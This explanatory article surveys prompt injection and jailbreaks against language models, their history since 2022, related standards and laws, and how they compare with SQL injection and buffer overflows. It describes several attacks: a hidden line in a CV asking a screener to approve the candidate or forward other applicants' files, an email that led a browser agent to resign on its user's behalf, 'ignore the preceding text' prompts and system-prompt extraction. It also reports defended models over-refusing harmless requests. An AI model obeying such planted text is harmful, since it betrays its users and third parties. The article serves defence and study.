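# Hardening language models against adversarial prompts, and how it differs from traditional cybersecurity

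## What is an adversarial prompt, and what does hardening a model against one involve?

An adversarial prompt is text, an image or a file designed to make a language model act against the intentions of its developer or user. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. It is trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, then trained further to answer questions, summarise documents and carry out instructions. Because it takes instructions in ordinary language, an attacker can manipulate it by putting the right words where it will read them, without using code or a stolen password. Hardening means making a system harder to attack in this way and limiting the harm when an attack succeeds.

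Prompt injection, the best-known family of these attacks, ranks first in the latest list of risks to language-model applications from OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security. OWASP compiles the list with hundreds of specialists, and the ranking rests more on their judgement than on recorded damage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP conceded that prompt injection would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to firms working hard to prevent such attacks, so that few clear cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found little to gain.

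### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time. Anything the developer, the user or anyone else wants the model to take into account must be in that same sequence.

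In a typical application, several authors contribute to the sequence of text the model reads. The firm that builds the application writes a system prompt, which usually comes first and gives standing instructions on what the model is for and how it should behave. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, gives the example of a prompt that tells the model it is a helpful and concise financial assistant. The user's question comes after the system prompt, along with any documents the application has looked up, which in NIST's example are a company's announcements and quarterly results. Earlier questions and answers also stay in the sequence.

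Special marker tokens usually show where one part ends and the next begins, and developers train their models to give the system prompt more weight than what follows. But the markers are tokens like the rest, and the model has only learned a tendency to favor the system prompt, which other text in the sequence can outweigh. Writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model makes no distinction internally between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". NIST likewise traces many of these applications' weaknesses to the lack of separate channels for the two, a flaw it likens to the one behind SQL injection, an attack on databases.

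### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Attacks differ in who writes the hostile text and whom it harms. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that a user writes to get a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by giving dangerous information it would normally refuse to give. Prompt injection is an attack in which the model treats untrusted text as an instruction. It is direct when the user types the text, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to disclose its confidential system prompt. In an indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker may never have accessed the system.

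| Attack | Who attacks | Who suffers | What the defence protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People whom the forbidden output could help to hurt, and the developer | The developer's limits on what the model will produce |
| Direct prompt injection | The user of an application | The firm that runs the application | The firm's instructions, confidential data and internal systems |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider who writes something the model will read | The user, or the firm for which the model works | The user's task, data and accounts |

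Sources differ on how to define jailbreaking and prompt injection. NIST now classes both jailbreaks and direct prompt injection as "direct prompting attacks", meaning any attack by the system's main user. An earlier edition of its taxonomy treated jailbreaking as part of direct prompt injection, which the software developer Simon Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short comment of January 2024. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101* treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method, so one attack can be both. OWASP's definition of prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, doesn't require an attacker, since it also covers a legitimate user's input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

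To stop a jailbreak, a defender has to judge whether the user's request is harmful. An indirect injection may ask for something harmless in itself, such as sending an email, and the request is wrong only because of where it came from. A model that is good at refusing jailbreaks can therefore still be poor at noticing indirect injections.

### A CV with a hidden line

Recruitment is a simple example, which David C also uses. A recruiter has a model score CVs against a job description, and one applicant has added a line of white text on the white page. The program that prepares the CV for the model extracts the words but discards their colour, size and position, so the model receives the white line as ordinary text. Text that is one point high or beyond the edge of the page reaches the model in the same way.

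Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, describes what a careless screening program then does: it puts the extracted text straight after the recruiter's instructions, with nothing to divide them. In simplified form the model receives, in this order:

1. the recruiter's instruction, to score the candidate from 0 to 100 on skills, experience and credentials;
2. the visible CV, with a name, a job title and a list of programming languages;
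3. the hidden line, which addresses the screener and asks it to approve the candidate.

A person who opens the file sees only the visible CV, but the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which it continues with a score. The score would have depended on how well the applicant's programming languages suited the job if the sequence had ended there. Instead, it ends with the hidden line, which is a request about the score. Training has made the model likely to follow requests in its input, so a high score becomes more probable. The applicant only added a sentence to their own CV and did not alter the program, the model or the recruiter's instruction.

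Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how far one added sentence can raise a CV in a model's ranking. They gave two models a job description for an IT support specialist and ten synthetic CVs of equal quality, one of which included a sentence telling the model to classify that candidate as superior to the others. Over 100 rounds, with the CVs reshuffled each time, the altered CV rose by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and by 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. If all ten CVs start with the same average rank, 5.5, the most one can gain is 4.5 places, so DeepSeek-V3.2 must have ranked the altered CV at or near the top almost every time. A sentence that praised the candidate without giving the model an instruction worked just as well on DeepSeek-V3.2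 but hardly at all on GPT-4o-mini.

The command also worked when applicants differed in quality. In a pool where half the applicants had ten years' experience and half had five, it raised a less experienced candidate by an average of 6.5 places with DeepSeek-V3.2, past several people with twice the experience. The gain shrank as more applicants used the command. In the pool of equally qualified applicants, it fell to almost nothing with DeepSeek-V3.2 once about eight in ten had used it. The experiment covered one job and one template, and both models are now well behind the best, so the results show that such a command can change rankings but are little guide to the size of the effect in hiring today.

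Applicants do try this, but few hide actual commands. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports deliberately hidden text in about 1 per cent of 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment firm hireEZ. More than nine in ten of these hid only professional content, mostly lists of skills. The researchers count this as prompt injection, but it is closer to lying on a CV than to giving a model orders, and applicants were already doing it in 2019 to get past older keyword-matching software. Their percentages imply that roughly 140 CVs, or seven in every ten thousand, contained hidden commands. The researchers had no data on hiring decisions, so nobody knows whether any of those applicants benefited.

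### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

So far the worst result is an undeserved score, which the recruiter can check against the CV. If the recruiter connects the same model to the office email account so that it can collect applications and invite promising candidates to interview, it becomes an agent, a language model that can act through tools. A tool is ordinary software, such as a browser, an email account or a command line, that the model can operate through its output. The model still produces only text. When that text is a request to send a message, the surrounding program sends the message, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. NIST describes an agent as a loop of this kind.

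A hidden line in a CV can now contain an instruction to forward the other applicants' files to an outside address, rather than just to approve the candidate. The model still continues the sequence containing the CV as before, but the continuation is now a command to the email software, and the program carries it out. This harms the other applicants, who never used the system. The recruiter may not notice, and nobody can recall the email. David C suggests measuring such a risk by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

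OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates the same thing with an attack on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. An email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. The user's request was harmless and clear, and wording it more carefully would not have made the email safe to read. OpenAI's automated attacker had found the weakness, and the company used the attack to harden the agent.

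### Where a defender can intervene

Developers can train the model to follow its legitimate instructions when untrusted content conflicts with them. They can add filters, which are separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions. They can also use ordinary software to limit the whole system, so that an agent that reads strangers' CVs cannot send files outside the firm, even if the model is tricked into trying.

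Training and filtering make a successful attack less likely, and limits on the system reduce what a successful attack can achieve. Few people in the field expect training and filtering to be enough on their own. OpenAI, which combines training with safeguards outside the model, compares prompt injection to online scams and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. OWASP advises designers to assume that the model will eventually fail to follow its instructions, and to restrict in advance what the model may do and what its output can reach.

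Hardening can also make a model less useful. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found that models trained against injection often refused harmless requests, in some tests merely because the request came second in the prompt. A screener that rejected every CV would be impossible to manipulate but useless to a recruiter, so a defender has to monitor ordinary performance as well as security.

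Security is usually measured by the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate means little unless the reader knows what the goal was. Baxi and colleagues counted any rise in rank, even by one place, as a success, and their one-sentence command succeeded in 85.4 per cent of rounds with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 59.7 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. Barach used a simulated screener to compare each doctored CV with its clean original, and counted a success if the screener obeyed the hidden text, raised the score by more than ten points out of 100 or moved the candidate into the top class. The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

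## Why did this practice emerge only after 2022?

The applicant's hidden request would have had no effect on an older program that counted keywords. Such a request works when a model follows instructions and an application gives it text from strangers. It endangers other people once the model can also operate an email account. Language models met these conditions one after another from 2022 on, and work on defences followed. Research on fooling systems that learn from data began about ten years earlier.

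### Adversarial examples, 2013 to 2019

Spammers were already misspelling words to get past learned filters in the early 2000s, but the modern study of such attacks dates from 2013. In separate papers that year, Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their colleagues showed that small, calculated changes to an input could make a trained classifier give the wrong answer. An image classifier uses a picture's pixels to compute a probability for each label on a fixed list. Someone with a copy of the classifier can work out whether lightening or darkening each pixel raises the probability of a wrong label, then shift every pixel slightly in that direction. Each change is too small to see, but together they can make the classifier label a picture of a bus as an ostrich.

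Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and the field around it adversarial machine learning. NIST's list of the field's best-known results includes altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into the opposite lane and stop signs that a classifier mistook for speed limit signs. The field was large before most people had heard of prompt injection. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

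In 2019 Eric Wallace and colleagues published a method for finding "universal adversarial triggers", short sequences of tokens that push a language model towards a chosen prediction when added to any text. The triggers often looked like gibberish, and an attacker had to find them by computation. At that time, an attacker could not expect a model to follow instructions written in ordinary sentences.

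### Models that follow instructions

GPT-3, which OpenAI first offered to developers in 2020, was trained only to continue text. OpenAI then trained versions of it to follow instructions, and made them the default for developers in January 2022. The first known report of prompt injection came on 3 May, when Preamble, an American AI company, emailed OpenAI about the weakness after finding it while using one of the new models to classify text. Preamble kept the matter private until 22 September. Its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reproduces the email. Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) gives the same order of events and names Jon Cefalu as the person who made the report.

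Others had found the weakness independently by the time Preamble went public. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, asked to translate text, instead obeyed an instruction in it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection and argued that it was a security exploit, not just an academic trick. Goodside soon suggested putting the untrusted text in quotation marks within a fixed format as a defence. Willison's post records both this defence and an attack that got past it.

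Academic work began in the same months. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) credits Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro with the first systematic study, which tested goal hijacking and prompt leaking on GPT-3 in 2022. Goal hijacking replaces the model's task with another, and prompt leaking gets the model to reveal its instructions. Preamble's researchers have some claim to being first, since Willison was already linking to their paper in September. Defences were further behind. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) describes a 2022 attempt to train models to resist prompt injection, when systematic defences were "largely unexplored". The paper also claims to have influenced later methods at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is hard to believe because it came out only in September 2025.

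Users can jailbreak a model only if its developer has given it rules. NIST describes attacks on a model's safeguards as a problem that emerged as developers added technical limits on misuse. ChatGPT, which refused many requests, opened to the public on 30 November 2022, and users were sharing jailbreaks within weeks.

Training language models to follow instructions made them useful to developers and predictable enough to attack. The original GPT-3, released in 2020, continued whatever text it received, so an attacker could probably have diverted it from its task too. But a model that often strays from its task without being attacked gives an attacker little to exploit, and few firms would build a product on it.

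### Text from strangers

In Goodside's demonstration, the person who typed the attack also received the bad translation. An attack can harm someone else only when the model reads one person's text while working for another. Willison saw that software built on GPT-3 already worked this way. OpenAI offered one model that took the developer's instruction and the customer's text separately, but it was vulnerable to the same attack.

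On 15 September 2022, three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work. Twitter users soon got the bot to repeat its instructions, which were to be positive about remote work. They also got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. These replies embarrassed the startup, but the bot could do little except tweet.

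In 2023 chatbots began to search the web, which exposed them to indirect prompt injection, an attack Kai Greshake and colleagues described that year. Direct attacks also continued. Deep and colleagues report that people extracted the full system prompts of Snapchat's My AI and Microsoft's Bing Chat that year, including Bing Chat's secret codename, Sydney.

HackAPrompt, a public competition in 2023, showed how many people could attack a language model. Its organisers invited anyone to try to make models abandon their instructions, and collected more than 600,000 adversarial prompts from around the world. Simple techniques, such as telling a model to ignore the preceding text, worked across the models in the contest. Those models are long out of date, so the prompts are poor evidence about current ones. But the contest did establish that people could attack a language model without the mathematics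 or the copy of the model usually needed to make an adversarial image.

### Tools and accounts

The third condition took the longest to develop. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes 2025 as the year chatbots became agents that plan and act. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel argued that this shift has made injection more dangerous and that most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them. Fogel works for a company that sells AI security, so he has an interest in the warning, but OWASP's ranking has moved in the same direction.

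"Excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 list, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The term covers harm that a model can do because its developer gave it more tools, permissions or freedom than its task required. Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), says this edition was the first to weigh the experts' ranking against a large body of recorded incidents, and that the two match most clearly on excessive agency. Prompt injection, by contrast, ranks first because of the experts' judgment. The incidents therefore support the worry about tools more firmly than the worry about hostile text, though excessive agency also includes accidents that involve no attack.

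Agents are now a consumer product. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects, all without being asked. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half. That figure doesn't measure regular use. An agent that reads its owner's incoming email and can spend their money meets all the conditions at once, and such agents have spread from specialists to the general public within about a year.

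### Lists, a taxonomy, a standard and a law

OWASP published its first list of risks to language-model applications in August 2023, eleven months after Willison's post. All three editions of the list have ranked prompt injection first. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. It counts more than 30,000 members in its generative-AI security project, but these are members of a LinkedIn group, which takes little effort to join.

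Standards bodies acted at about the same time. NIST's taxonomy of March 2025 gives direct and indirect prompt injection separate entries and identifiers, so that a firm and its auditor can be sure they mean the same thing. A draft successor, released on 9 November 2026, concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them (NIST, 2026). ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, published technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025. It became a European Standard in December, as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025).

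| Text | Status in December 2026 | What it says about prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for language-model applications | Voluntary; third edition, August 2026 | Puts prompt injection first; advises developers to minimise a model's tools and permissions |
| OWASP list for agents | Voluntary; December 2025 | Puts "agent goal hijack" first, with hidden prompts as the example |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary; March 2025, with a new draft open for comment until 18 December | Defines direct and indirect attacks and discusses mitigations and their limits; imposes no duties |
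| ETSI standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding; December 2025 | Requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks; recommends a log of changes to system prompts |
| EU AI Act | Law; duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Requires protection against inputs designed to make a model err; does not name prompt injection |

The ETSI standard gives the most practical detail. It requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to check and clean data and inputs. It also requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends logging changes to system prompts. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the reasons AI needs special treatment, but none of the numbered provisions mentions it. The provision on threat modelling names attacks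 on training data and privacy instead, so readers have to infer a duty to address prompt injection from the general requirement to withstand adversarial attacks. A more useful provision may be the one that requires developers to tell operators about any security threat they cannot resolve, and operators to tell users. No developer has resolved prompt injection, so this provision effectively requires them to disclose it.

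The EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts with the force of law. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. It lists adversarial examples, poisoned training data and attacks on confidentiality. These terms come from research on classifiers but are broad enough to include a hostile prompt. Software that screens job applications counts as high-risk, so the recruiter's CV screener would fall under the article. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply first to uses such as recruitment, and later to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

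These bodies agree on much, but they did not reach their views independently. A NIST researcher, Apostol Vassilev, sat on the review board for OWASP's list for agents, and ETSI cites both OWASP and NIST. Their agreement shows that the field has a common vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence that the field has its priorities right.

### The timetable of SQL injection

The history of SQL injection suggests how long such a problem can last. David C writes that security researchers first described it in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few sites had protected themselves. In his account, such attacks are now rare on websites, but it took a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. He fears prompt injection will follow the same course, because firms are again building a vulnerable technology into most of their applications.

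The dates are his own broad estimates, and "rare" needs some qualification, because in 2023 criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than two thousand organisations. If prompt injection attacks also peaked about twelve years after they were first described, the peak would come around 2034.

Institutions have responded faster to prompt injection than they did to SQL injection. OWASP published its first general list of web risks in 2003, about five years after SQL injection was first described, but published its list for language models less than a year after prompt injection was named. However, language models are also spreading faster than web applications did, and SQL injection declined because programmers had a reliable remedy, which was to send commands and data to the database separately. Four days after naming prompt injection,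 Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". He had hoped for an equivalent remedy, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the time. Without one, prompt injection may follow the early course of SQL injection, but there is no good reason to expect a similar decline.

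### Is it adversarial machine learning under a new name?

A sceptic could say that only the label was new in 2022. If prompt injection is an input that makes a trained model go wrong, researchers had been studying it since 2013. The official classifications support this view. NIST treats prompt injection as a branch of adversarial machine learning, and OWASP's *Input threats* lists it beside evasion, the usual term for attacks on classifiers. Preamble's researchers called their own attacks "handcrafted adversarial examples". Defences against the old and new attacks also share a lack of formal proof. NIST notes that cryptographers can prove some algorithms secure under stated conditions, but nobody has such proofs for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, so people adopt many defences because they appear to work.

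The objection is much weaker when applied to the defender's goal. An adversarial image stays close to the original, so researchers can define success exactly. A classifier *f* is robust at a picture *x* if *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* smaller than some bound *ε*. Hostile instructions have no such bound. An applicant can put the same request to the screener in one polite sentence, in a page of invented policy or in Welsh, and no useful measure of distance covers all of these while excluding honest CVs.

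The attacker's reward is also different. Someone who fools an image classifier gets a wrong label from a fixed list, and the harm depends on how the designers of the car or camera use that label. An attacker who fools an agent can choose any action its tools allow. The harm therefore depends heavily on the agent's permissions, which ordinary software controls and which researchers on image classifiers seldom had to consider. The older field supplied much of the theory and many of the attack methods, but a firm that hardens the recruiter's agent also has to decide whether the agent should be able to send email at all, which is a question from computer security.

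## How is a prompt attack like, and unlike, a classic software attack?

Programs were running data as instructions by mistake long before language models existed. In SQL injection, which prompt injection is named after, an attacker types part of a database command into a form meant for ordinary data. Nobody has managed to copy the fix for prompts, because of how that fix works.

### A query that changes its meaning

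Suppose the recruiter's website lets applicants check their progress by entering a private code. The website looks up their applications in a database using SQL, the standard language for databases. It builds each SQL command by joining three strings: a fixed opening, whatever the visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark.

```
"SELECT name, status FROM applicants WHERE code = '" + input + "'"
```

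When an applicant types K7M2, the database receives this:

```
SELECT name, status FROM applicants WHERE code = 'K7M2'
```

The command asks for the name and status on any row whose code is K7M2, and the quotation marks show where the code begins and ends. Now someone types `x' OR '1'='1` instead:

```
SELECT name, status FROM applicants WHERE code = 'x' OR '1'='1'
```

The apostrophe after the x closes the code early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. It looks for every row where the code is x or where 1 equals 1. Since 1 always equals 1, the visitor gets the name and status of every applicant. The database has correctly run a valid command. The fault is in the website's program, which merged the input into the command before sending it to the database. The same fault can also cause trouble by accident. In a search by surname, the apostrophe in O'Brien would break the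 command.

A programmer could try to reject suspicious input, but would have to foresee every trick and would annoy people called O'Brien. The cure is a parameterised query, in which the program first sends the database a command with a gap in it:

```
SELECT name, status FROM applicants WHERE code = ?
```

The database analyses this command before it receives any input, and determines that it concerns one table, returns two columns and makes one comparison. It then puts what the visitor typed into the gap as a value. If the visitor types `x' OR '1'='1`, the database looks for an applicant whose code is that twelve-character string and finds none. The apostrophes have no effect because the command has already been analysed. The programmer doesn't have to recognise the attack, and the protection extends to inputs nobody has thought of yet. However, the gap can hold only a value, so a program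 that lets visitors choose which table to search needs another safeguard, such as a fixed list of tables.

### The same mistake in memory

A buffer overflow involves machine code instead of SQL. Suppose a program reserves 64 bytes of memory for an applicant's name. It keeps the return address nearby, which tells the processor where to continue when the current routine ends. If the program copies the name without checking its length, a longer name spills over and replaces the return address. An attacker can submit a "name" that contains machine code, along with a new return address that points to it. When the routine ends, the processor jumps to that code and runs it.

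This works because computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and their bytes look alike. With non-executable memory, the operating system marks the regions that hold data, and the processor will not run anything stored there.

The remedy for buffer overflows was less complete than the one for SQL injection. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, describe how attackers got around non-executable memory by chaining together pieces of the program's own code, which the processor would still run. Defenders also randomised the layout of memory and placed check values beside return addresses, but attackers found ways past those too. Languages such as Rust eventually prevented most overflows. Pant and colleagues estimate that the whole effort took about three decades.

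In both cases, instructions and data share one channel, and an attacker writes data that the machine treats as instructions. The most helpful remedy is a boundary that the machine enforces whatever the data contains. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in cross-site scripting, where a web page runs a stranger's comment as code. They also draw a comparison with old telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as the caller's voice until the industry moved the signals to a separate channel. They summarise this history as "detection lost and structure won". The applicant's hidden line fits the pattern well, so a security engineer would naturally look for an equivalent of the placeholder in a parameterised query.

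### Why a prompt has no gap to fill

A database can fix the structure of a command before any values arrive because SQL has a grammar and a separate part of the database applies it first. A language model has no such stage, and putting markers around a CV does not create one, because the markers are tokens like the rest of the text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such markers as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

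Even with better markers, models would have a difficulty that SQL never had, because people often want a model to do what a document says, whereas a database never needs to do what a surname says. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against prompt injection, sorts requests by how much they leave to outside text. A request to change the user's address to one given in full leaves nothing to outside text. A request to pay the bill in a certain file leaves the amount and the payee to the file. A request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the choice of action to the list, so a model that treated the list purely as data would do nothing. *AutoDojo* found that defences worked less well on requests that left more to outside text.

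An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that settles disputes for an online marketplace. The user tells it to base a refund on the order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence states that the authorised total is $1,074.99. If the agent believes the buyer's figure, it still carries out the user's task but refunds $175 too much. In tests on five models without a defence, false claims about the rules, the available actions or the current facts succeeded more often on average than direct statements of what the attacker wanted. A defence that detected and removed injections cut the success rate of direct statements to 2.4 per cent, but false claims about the current facts still succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time.

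These Amazon researchers therefore define an indirect injection in terms of authority, as an attempt by outside content to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, a lie about the damage would be misinformation rather than an injection, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) similarly predicts that separating instructions from data will stop many injections but won't keep hostile data out of the details an agent passes to its tools.

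Parameterised queries keep an applicant's input from altering the query, but they don't check whether the degree on the applicant's record is real. Though a false degree isn't considered SQL injection, the Amazon definition of prompt injection includes this kind of fraud, which parameterised queries were never meant to stop.

### Measuring the boundary

How far a model separates instructions from data is something researchers can measure. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, an instruction and some data. They take a task *s*, a text *d* and a short extra request *x*, which they call a probe. They then compare the model's output when the probe sits with the data and when it sits with the instruction:

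sep(*g*) = average of *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

*D* is any measure of how much the two sets of possible outputs differ. A model that only joins its inputs has the same fault as the recruiter's website and scores zero, because *s* + *x* + *d* is the same string whichever input the probe belongs to.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the researchers looked for telltale words in the model's answers. One task asks the model to classify the mood of a paragraph about a disappointing product launch. The probe at the end of the paragraph asks what a group of crows is called. If the answer includes the word "murder", the model has answered the probe instead of treating it as part of the text. The practical score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only those it answers when they are in the instruction. The test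 set has 9,160 examples.

Nine models scored between 13.3 and 73.2 per cent when the system prompt held the instruction and the user's message held the data. GPT-4 scored only 20.8 per cent, and larger or newer models did no better than smaller ones in the same family. The researchers suspected that weaker models often ignored the probe because they could not handle two tasks at once. The test was harsh in one way, because developers train chatbots to answer what users ask. GPT-4's score rose to 95.3 per cent when the researchers chose the best of several prompts that told the model what to treat as data. It still wrongly answered about 400 probes, and it may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to help write the test.

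Further training raised the seven smaller models to an average of 95.5 per cent, but they also answered fewer of the probes placed in the instruction, which they should answer. The share answered fell from 67.8 to 50 per cent, and for Llama-2, an older Meta model, from 83.3 to 16.5 per cent. Some of the models may have learned to ignore any second request, the kind of shortcut Li and colleagues later found in models trained against injection.

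These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The probes were also harmless questions, so a high score shows that a model keeps to its task, not that it withstands someone trying to divert it. But the weakness the researchers identified persists. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models still judge who is speaking mainly by how a text sounds, even when the markers around it indicate a different speaker.

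### What the inseparability theorem proves

Measurements can't rule out a better model. Pant and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a proof, published in June 2026, that perfect prevention is impossible in a broad class of models. The property they want concerns a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, use a tool or write to memory. If two untrusted texts *u* and *u′* mean the same, then the model should make the same control decisions for both:

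*u* ≡ *u′* implies control(*s*, *u*) = control(*s*, *u′*)

for every trusted instruction *s*. A model may refuse a request because of what it asks for, but not because someone has written it in an unusual encoding or added a meaningless string to it.

The theorem applies to models that meet three conditions. They process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal computation, nothing in their design enforces a record of where each piece of text came from, and their control decisions are made by that same computation. The third condition excludes systems in which separate software decides whether the model may use a tool. Most current language models meet all three conditions when they run without such software.

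The argument starts with the question of origin. Suppose an observer sees one of the model's internal states and has to guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, when both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

*P* = ½ (1 − *TV*)

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of text never produce the same state and 0 if they produce every state equally often. At a distance of 0.98, even the best guesser is wrong 1 per cent of the time. Overlap is certain at the point of entry, because the word "please" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains.

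A model must process untrusted text to respond to it, so that text contributes to the computation that decides what the model does. The same request can be written in endless ways, and training covers only some of them. Correct behaviour on those examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest, so no defence inside that shared computation can guarantee it for every request.

This last step supports less than the theorem's wording suggests. Training on examples can't prove that a model will treat every rewording alike, just as testing can't prove that ordinary software has no bugs. But Pant and colleagues conclude that the property actually fails for some pair of texts, which doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee. A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would treat all rewordings alike, and it could have exactly the architecture they describe. The property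 is therefore possible in principle, and the proof shows only that examples alone can't certify it.

The property also matches prompt injection only loosely. A screener that obeyed every hidden request, however the applicant worded it, would satisfy the property. Another screener might violate the property by changing harmless decisions when a CV's formatting changes, without giving any applicant an advantage.

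The theorem also doesn't establish how often attacks succeed. Its conclusion would hold whether a model failed once in ten attempts or once in a billion. When Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two small models, both models refused all five. The attacks did change the length and phrasing of the answers. The researchers take this as a sign that untrusted text reaches the relevant computation, but they concede that such changes don't violate the property in its strict sense.

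A second impossibility result concerns wrappers, which alter a prompt before the model sees it. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that if a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and keeps similar prompts similar, it must let through at least one prompt exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. The result doesn't cover filters that block prompts outright, because they can treat similar prompts very differently. These proofs give a firm a strong reason to distrust any vendor who promises complete protection, but they don't establish how much protection is possible.

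### Three analogies and their advice

A firm's response to prompt injection depends partly on which older problem the firm thinks it resembles. If that problem is code injection, the advice is to separate instructions from data. David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers this comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a fix like the parameterised query. He thinks that marking data, training models to favour their instructions and detecting attacks are all attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so they may never stop prompt injection entirely.

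David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges on someone else's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the original case, a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. One user, who had no right to alter the billing records, named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records with its notes.

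Hardy concluded that the compiler had the system's authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write notes, but no way to specify which one it was using. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the notes file. Since the user had none for the billing file, the compiler could not have written to it on the user's behalf.

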